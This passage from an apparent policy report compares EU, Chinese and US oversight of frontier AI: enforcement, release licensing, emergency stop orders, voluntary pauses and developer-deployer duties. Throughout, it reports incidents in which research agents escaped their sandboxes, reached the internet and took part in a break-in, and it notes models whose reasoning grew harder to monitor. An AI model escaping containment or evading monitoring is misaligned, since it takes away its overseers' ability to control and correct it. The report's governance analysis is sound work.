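By 9 October the Commission had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). On the same day Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the AI Office's requests covered whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

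*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. So four months after gaining its powers, it had announced no formal investigation, order or fine against either company.

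Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, a developer breaks the law when it assesses the risk badly, even if the escape happened in an exempt test. The argument could work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on the market, because Commission guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. It looks weaker for Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

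### Which office supervises the clinical assistant?

The AI Office would supervise the underlying model. National authorities would supervise the assistant, because the software firm built it on another company's model. The EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so until then the authorities have to rely on older laws, including those on medical devices.

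When a company sells a product built on its own model, the AI Office also supervises that product's compliance with the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI systems that EU institutions use.

This split keeps expertise about frontier models in one place, so 27 countries don't each need a team that can test them. But the dosing error in the hospital example came partly from the model and partly from the assistant, and neither office would automatically see both causes. The AI Office has opened a channel, announced by the European Commission in August, for downstream companies to report developers. The software firm could use it if the developer withheld its documentation. National authorities also vary in readiness, and the Commission acknowledged that enforcement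 would depend on member states appointing them and giving them enough resources.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also covers ChatGPT, as a designated search service. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to children, and damage to elections or mental health. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for a model under the AI Act.

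A separate Commission team enforces the DSA, so OpenAI may have to answer to two sets of officials about the same product. To limit the duplication, the preamble to the AI Act presumes that a model built into a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties if the company follows the DSA's rules on risk, unless the model brings significant systemic risks that those rules don't cover. The DSA team would be the natural one to act if ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's eating disorder, while the AI Office would handle an agent that broke out of OpenAI's research computers.

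### Whose definition of "safe" does the AI Office enforce?

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the law using definitions it has little power over. For example, developers must justify the level of risk they accept under the code, but they have a good deal of freedom to decide what counts as a justification.

She gives an example from OpenAI's published test results for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested whether the model could do certain dangerous tasks, the model sometimes refused to try. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so OpenAI cautiously counted each one as a success at the task. Another developer could choose differently. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 50. Its developer could report a success rate of 70% by counting refusals as successes, 20% by counting them as failures, or 40% by leaving them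 out. All three figures would be accurate, but only the first would exceed a danger threshold of 50%.

The same document reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and, according to Martino Lena, treated its alignment as the main safeguard. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in November that it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Better tests might show how much monitoring had weakened, but someone still has to decide how much weakening is acceptable, and OpenAI made that decision for Astra.

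The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others make a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computation they used and how their models did in tests. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims.

The best reply is that the Commission doesn't have to accept a company's definitions. The Act's duties bind developers whatever their documents contain, and Article 92 lets the Commission run its own test and decide how to count refusals. Fixed official definitions would also go out of date quickly. Martino Lena accepts much of this and thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

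This reply is right about the law but assumes that the AI Office has people who can tell when a definition is misleading. An evaluation unit of about 40 can challenge a few important choices but will have to let most pass. It could at least require every developer to report results in the same format, with completed, failed and refused tasks in separate columns. That would take developers little effort and make their figures comparable.

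Outside evaluators could supply more of the missing expertise. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office plans a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period, with access much like an employee's. These evaluators might examine internal models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records. The Commission has not settled who would grade them, or when a developer could delay or redact their reports. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

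### China's review before launch

China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement.

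Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this includes ordinary chatbots. The provider assesses the service itself or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC. Filing works much like a licence, because the provider has to complete it before launch. The CAC announced that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024.

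A company that builds an app on a model already on file only has to register the app with the local office. Local offices registered 105 apps or features this way in 2024. The clinical assistant might not even need to be registered, because the measures exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

The detailed requirements come from a national standards committee. Its document TC260-003, from February 2024, lists 31 risks, including content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. It also sets pass marks:

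- On at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

These pass marks are far more specific than anything in the EU's code, and the limit on refusals is clever because it stops a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. But the marks are lenient, since a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The company also builds its own question bank, so it can choose questions that its service handles well. The test checks single answers, so it would reveal almost nothing about an agent that works for days and looks for a way out of its sandbox. Much of the test measures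 political censorship, which doesn't show whether a model is safe.

The provider's duties continue after launch. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep records and report the case. Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and one in the file's data. The EU's labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026.

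Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also discusses more extreme risks, including loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. On 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, the national economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If these standards become binding and cover training, they would apply to models that the filing system leaves out.

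### How thorough are the checks?

Chinese officials test models as well as reading the paperwork. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local CAC officials were asking models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance large batches of questions, many about politics, and were reviewing training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company said that it failed the first time without a clear explanation and then needed months of adjustments, so officials do turn services away. The state publishes a list of the services that pass, but not their scores or its reasons for rejecting others, so outsiders can't judge how well the review deals with anything except speech.

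The CAC also looks for services that skip the process. In June 2025 it announced that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. That suggests the CAC has many staff and wants to use them, though the count doesn't measure how dangerous the products were.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not published the results of any model evaluation under Article 92. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered containment and monitoring in much more depth than the Chinese pass marks do. It is still unknown whether the Commission can check the answers.

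The EU and China may both be better at setting up institutions than at testing models or verifying what companies claim. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found this pattern in most of the 24 countries it assessed for their readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public information and does not rank countries. Chinese developers including Alibaba and Baidu contributed to it, and one of its leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, so it was not the work of one side alone.

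### The five jobs compared

| Job | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The Act sets duties, the code adds detail, and each developer chooses its own risk limits | State bodies set the rules and the pass marks |
| Checking | Developers test their models, and the AI Office can demand documents or run its own tests | Companies assess their services, and officials review and test them before launch |
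| Deciding on release | The developer decides, but the Commission can restrict a model | A public chatbot can't launch until its provider has completed the filing |
| Stopping a system | The Commission can order a withdrawal or recall | Officials can order a suspension, and providers must act against illegal output and users |
| Paying for harm | The Commission can fine developers, and victims need other laws | Officials can penalise providers, and victims need other laws |

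China's system gives the state more control over release than the EU's does, and it requires the company to show that a service meets the standard. It can work on this scale because the test is short and the pass marks are fixed. A similar review for the risk of losing control of an AI would need a test that does not yet exist. The EU's approach suits that kind of risk better, since officials can question a developer's reasoning without a pass mark, but it lets the model reach the public before they have finished their questions.

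Qiao and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility according to who actually controls a model, its permissions and its uses, and who has the information and ability to respond. By that standard, the largest gap in both systems is the supervision of models that developers keep internal. A Chinese company would not have to file a model like Internal Model 1 under the 2023 measures if it never offered the model to the public, and the EU's research exemption might cover the same model in Europe. Embedded evaluators in the EU or life-cycle standards in China could close the gap, but in early December 2026 both were still plans.

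## Who decides whether a model is released, and who can stop it?

Chinese officials must approve a public chatbot before it launches, while the EU lets developers release models first and can restrict them later. In early December 2026, no US federal law required developers to ask permission to release a model, but the Trump administration was holding some models back. Members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give officials a formal role in release decisions.

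### Four release rules

Release rules differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. If the company decides alone, or a public body only tests the model and gives advice, the company can release the model without hearing from officials. Under a waiting period, the company gives notice and may release the model after a set time unless officials object. Under a licence, it can't release the model until they agree. American drug law uses a waiting period for trials and a licence for sales. A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration orders a hold, but it can't sell the drug without approval.

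| Rule | If officials are slow | If officials are mistaken or biased | If the company is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides alone | No effect | They have no formal say, but may stretch other laws | The model goes out |
| Government tests and advises | The model goes out untested | A wrong report hurts the company or falsely reassures the public | It can ignore a warning |
| Waiting period | The model goes out when time runs out | They can block a safe model, but have to object | It can hand over a thin file and let the clock run |
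| Licence | Safe models wait too | They can block a model by doing nothing | It has to persuade officials first |

Slow testing would matter a great deal. Suppose five developers each release six major versions a year, 30 in total, and a testing centre can examine only 12. If the centre only advises, 18 versions are released untested each year. If each release needs a licence, none are released untested, but the queue grows by 18 a year, so after one year a new applicant would wait about 18 months. Under a waiting period, officials might object to every model they hadn't yet tested, which would in effect create a licensing requirement without a vote in Congress.

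Now suppose the centre can test all 30 models, and three of them are dangerous. The tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. On average the centre would flag 2.4 dangerous models and 2.7 safe ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A developer could honestly believe that the warning about its own model was a mistake, and if the warning was only advice, it would probably release the model. Requiring a licence would stop the 2.4 dangerous models and delay the 2.7 safe ones, perhaps including a better model for the hospital's clinical assistant. That delay seems worthwhile if a second test can clear the safe models in a few weeks, but less so if it takes a year.

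A licence is also the easiest rule to abuse, since an official can punish a company simply by not acting on its application. A well-connected company might get quick approval for a model that should have failed. With a waiting period, officials who want to stop a release must at least make an objection that the company can challenge. American merger law puts more of the burden on the government. The companies usually wait 30 days, and officials who still object generally have to persuade a court to stop the deal. A 2026 House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a similar step. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model's release if a licensed private verifier found it too dangerous.

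Leaving the decision to the company avoids all these problems, but then nobody outside the company can correct its mistakes. ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups argued in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them, even internally.

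The best rule may depend on how the company plans to release the model. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it after a mistaken release, which limits the damage to what the model does before then. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, so officials' only chance to prevent the damage is to stop the release beforehand. The case for a licence is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

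### How the Trump administration came to hold models back

American officials began with voluntary tests. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's testing centre, later called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their new models before and after release. By June 2026 it had similar agreements with three more developers. The centre could suggest improvements, but the developer decided whether to release the model.

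According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. They took the risks much more seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and they learned how well it could hack.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the order concerned cyber defence. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it also told officials to give priority to defending federal and military systems and set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.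 The clearinghouse would coordinate finding software flaws, fixing them and distributing the fixes, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A short delay makes sense for cyber defence, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get access to it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, which calls this use of the law awkward. Congress wrote export law to control which foreigners get American technology, and the law can apply even when those foreigners are inside the United States. A company with millions of users can't easily sort them by nationality, so a limit on foreign access could lead it to switch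 a model off for everyone. Export law has no safety test that the company could pass to get the model back.

Britain's AI Security Institute was already testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the Commerce Department had either eased the restriction on foreign access or allowed that use.

Officials seem to have kept intervening, as ARI reported in August. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval for each release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Outsiders can't easily tell how many models this has affected, because the criteria are secret. Some models are still released, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July.

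The legal basis is also unclear. The June order can't supply one by itself, since it makes the review voluntary. Export law might supply one, and officials may not need to use it often, because a company that has watched the Commerce Department switch off a rival's models has a good reason to wait when an official asks it to.

By early September the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the testing. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the allegation that the framework could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI. For example, an official with a secret veto could offer to approve a chatbot if its developer changed how it described the president. The lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone has done this, but a developer refusing such an offer would have no published rule to cite.

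### OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. Under the proposal, Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once the centre was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.

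CAISI could then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. The law would set a deadline for the test. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline was 30 days, and on day 25 CAISI found that a model would help a novice attack a water plant. CAISI could recommend a stronger filter, and the developer could either add it or release the model on day 31 and publish its reasons for disagreeing. If CAISI was still setting up its computers on day 30, the developer could release the model before anyone in government had tested it.

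*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI is able to test. Congress could in practice end the tests by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything. OpenAI's deadline does protect companies from officials who would deliberately use delay against them, but a fairer rule might let CAISI extend a late test once, for a fixed time and with written reasons, so that an ordinary staff shortage didn't cancel the test.

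OpenAI also proposes that CAISI certify private assessors to carry out periodic reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that these assessors would have to start from scratch and that, with only about five frontier developers to review, government testers could be faster and more independent. The Washington Examiner piece defends licensed private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. That may be a reason to let several bodies try different methods, but it doesn't guarantee that a private body will find a good test sooner.

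Publishing CAISI's findings would still put some pressure on developers. A company that released a model against an official warning would struggle to defend itself in court if the predicted harm occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this liability the plan's backstop, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle.

The compulsory test would not have applied to Internal Model 1, the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The periodic reviews would cover highly capable internal models, but the duty to report incidents would apply only to deployed models.

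### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Congress has since moved towards stronger powers. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three main bills of early December would instead leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

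| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Government's say over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | IVOs | Officials can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | A model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

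MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system. Developers apparently need the administration's agreement already, but a law would at least give them a procedure and let them challenge a refusal in court. As with other licensing systems, applications could back up. Private verifiers could shorten the testing, but developers would still have to wait for the official decision.

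FRONTIER relies more on emergency powers. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to cover a model's development and storage as well as its use, so an order could apply to a model that a company had not released. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each ordinary violation, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Another tracker, PRIA, lists penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison for defying an emergency order.

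These penalties are serious, but without binding standards a developer might first learn that officials considered its model too dangerous when the order arrived. Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Obernolte, who led that version with her, had not formally joined the new one by 4 December.

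Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers could use them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published on 19 November, presents the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Even SAFE's tests might have come too late for Internal Model 1, because its agents got onto the internet while OpenAI was still training it. But evaluators inside the company might have heard about that.

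SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop it. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because an inspector can count chips and the hours they run, while a measure of capability depends on the choice of tests. But if a company's methods became three times as efficient in a year, it could train a much better model with the same number of chips, so CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

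CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The phrase needs a definition, and ARI's blueprint has one that an inspector could use. Its criteria are whether people can step in before an AI's output enters the wider research, whether they have enough time and information to check each step, and whether the procedures leave them in real control.

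Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators, but the Hugging Face break-in came only about two months after OpenAI began training the research models involved. At that pace, developers could build and replace several generations of models before the evaluators start work.

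All three bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### How a 72-hour emergency order would work

A release rule doesn't help much when a model turns dangerous between reviews. ARI would therefore let a few senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order a particular safeguard or a recall. The law would specify which offices hold these powers, and technical staff would advise the officials.

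Suppose this power had existed in July 2026 and OpenAI had told the government about its agents on Monday 20 July, the day its staff linked them to the break-in. ARI doesn't specify the maximum time a court may take, so this example assumes 14 days.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 July, noon | An official orders OpenAI to stop running Internal Model 1, and the order takes effect at once |
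| Wednesday 22 July | The government asks a court to extend the order, which stays in force while the court considers it |
| Thursday 23 July, noon | The order would have lapsed here if the government had not gone to court |
| Before Wednesday 5 August | The court extends the order if it finds substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and OpenAI can appeal |
| Wednesday 5 August | The order lapses if the court has not ruled |

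The government can act quickly under this procedure, but it soon has to defend its decision. An official with a political motive could stop a model for three days, and would then need evidence. Congress would have to forbid a second order on the same facts, because otherwise the official could issue a new one every 72 hours.

The court's decision might have been close. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents took only a limited amount of data and that the attack was over. The government could have replied that agents had escaped more than once and might again. A judge with no training in AI would have had about two weeks to choose between these arguments. Halting a research model while the judge decided would have harmed few outsiders, but the same order against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the break-in, would have cut off every customer.

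The order would also have come 55 days after an agent first reached the internet. ARI tries to shorten such delays by requiring government examiners to report any imminent danger immediately.

ARI expects emergency orders to be rare, because each developer's safety framework would already have to state when the developer must stop. If the regulator and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the company would halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. This rule could be more powerful than the emergency order because it lacks the order's 72-hour limit. A slow or hostile regulator could hold up a model by keeping the dispute open, so a deadline and a right to go to court would be useful here too.

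### What companies have stopped by themselves

Developers have stopped some work without being ordered to. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research agent got limited access to the internet.

Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. On a trial basis, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model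 for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, but a small number is plausible because other developers keep working during the delay and Anthropic's own research continues. A delay by one company does very little to slow the whole field, but the six weeks may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to make its model harder to steal or misuse.

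Many people in the industry want a way to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the office of Representative George Whitesides. Whitesides is among the sponsors of a bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Officials would then know when a pause might be needed, but the bill would not impose one.

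### Why developers can't simply agree to pause

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause by AI developers. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. A promise among rivals not to train or sell better models until some date could look very much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

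A company that pauses alone doesn't have this problem, and nor do companies that stop because a valid law requires it. Cases between these two are harder. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Supporting a policy in public is very different from signing a contract, and the subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing dates with their rivals.

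Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption for safety could also cover a deal to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor.

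Lawmakers have made more progress on sharing information. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill to let AI companies exchange information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). In its blueprint, OpenAI likewise asks for legal certainty for developers that share testing methods and lessons from incidents. Neither proposal clearly protects an agreement to stop training.

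A public rule could achieve much of what a joint pause would, without any agreement between companies. If the law required every developer to stop when its agents escaped or a test result crossed a set threshold, no developer would have to trust its rivals to stop voluntarily. The rule would still bind only companies within the regulator's jurisdiction, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort.

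## How is responsibility split between the developer and the companies that use its model?

Release rules and emergency orders bind developers. Once a model is on sale, other companies decide what to use it for, which records to connect it to and who checks its output. In the hypothetical hospital case, a software firm built the clinical assistant and a hospital put it on the wards. A law that bound only the developer would not cover two of the three organisations that could have prevented the child's overdose.

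### Four principles for dividing the duties

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for deciding who should do what:

- Control gives the duty to whoever decides how the system is designed or used.
- Foreseeability gives it to whoever could reasonably have expected the harm.
- Benefit gives it to whoever profits from the AI.
- Capability gives it to whoever has the skills, money and access to fix the problem.

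Teichmann, a Swiss lawyer, thinks the four together keep any company from being overburdened or blaming the others. That works for some tasks. For example, only the developer can retrain the model, and only the hospital can train its doctors.

Responsibility for the overdose is harder to assign because the developer controls the model, while the hospital controls the notes that left out the unit. The developer knew that the model guessed and the nurses knew that units were missing, so each could foresee half of the problem. The software firm earns money from every sale but can't retrain the developer's model.

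The conflict is even sharper for open-weight models. A developer loses control of a model once anyone can download it, which suggests lighter duties, but it is still best able to test the model for dangerous abilities, which suggests heavier ones. The EU AI Act gives open-source models a documentation exemption, in line with the developer's loss of control, but withholds it from the most powerful models, in line with the developer's ability to test them.

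### What providers and deployers owe under EU law

The Act assigns most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider, which in the hospital case is the software firm. The provider must manage the system's risks, document and test it, make sure people can oversee it, and have it assessed before sale. After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and deal with serious incidents.

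Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and make sure the data it enters are suitable. It must also watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that most of these are duties to take care. The hospital therefore has to monitor the assistant, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no patient will be harmed. It has a stricter duty to suspend the system as soon as it has reason to think the system may be dangerous.

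A tool that suggests drug doses would almost certainly count as high-risk. AI medical devices that need outside certification are automatically high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, and the EU's 2026 amendments did not exempt them. The tool would therefore have to meet both the AI Act and medical device law. One certification body can check it against both in a single procedure, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* by Team-NB, which represents those bodies.

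The AI Act's duties don't apply to such devices until August 2028, and some details are still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, left the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that buys a system can take over the provider's duties, sometimes without meaning to. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen.

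| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The hospital sells the clinical assistant to other hospitals under its own brand |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | The hospital connects the assistant to the pumps that deliver drugs |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A retailer turns a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants |

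The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A habit of guessing at missing units counts as a known failure mode.

However, the original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer might therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, asks what form such a restriction must take and whether the developer must also support it with technical safeguards.

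Schnurr also asks whether a developer that uses this exemption still has duties under paragraph 4 of Article 25. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its parts suppliers specifying the information and help the suppliers will give. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of parts, so the developer in the hospital case needs an agreement with the software firm. Paragraph 4 does not exempt suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, but it lets the two companies decide most of the agreement's content.

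A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. As Schnurr notes, a provider can therefore save itself later work by describing its planned updates broadly. If a plan allows each monthly update to lower accuracy by up to half a percentage point, twelve updates could lower it by six points in a year without a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

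### When retraining creates a new model

A software firm may also retrain the model, for instance on medical notes. It then has to work out whether it has become the developer of a new general-purpose model, with duties to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, and that most fine-tuning uses far less.

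If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit for a firm that modifies it is a third of that, or 10^25. Fine-tuning the model with 10^21 operations would use a ten-thousandth of the limit. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that a firm over the limit is responsible only for its modification. The original developer's own later training doesn't create a new model, however much computation it uses.

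This rule is easy to apply, because a firm can count the operations before it starts retraining. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. A small amount of retraining could teach the assistant never to leave a dose blank, which would make it more dangerous on a ward that omits units. Teichmann would consider how far the behaviour has changed and whether the model has a new high-risk use, though both are harder to measure. This weakness matters less for the clinical assistant, because the software firm is already responsible for the assistant as the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never retrains the model.

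### US frontier laws stop at the developer

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois bind only developers, so they put no duties on the software firm or the hospital. A developer could comply with all three without telling the software firm that the model guesses at missing units.

Other American regulators would have to deal with the overdose. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that counts as a medical device, but federal law excludes some software that advises doctors if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. If the assistant qualified for this exclusion, the courts and the authorities that oversee hospitals and doctors would handle the case.

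The narrow American approach spares small companies a second set of AI rules, and a developer can't pass its duties under these laws on to its customers. But the approach relies on contracts to get a developer's warning to the hospital ward.

### A wrong dose after an update

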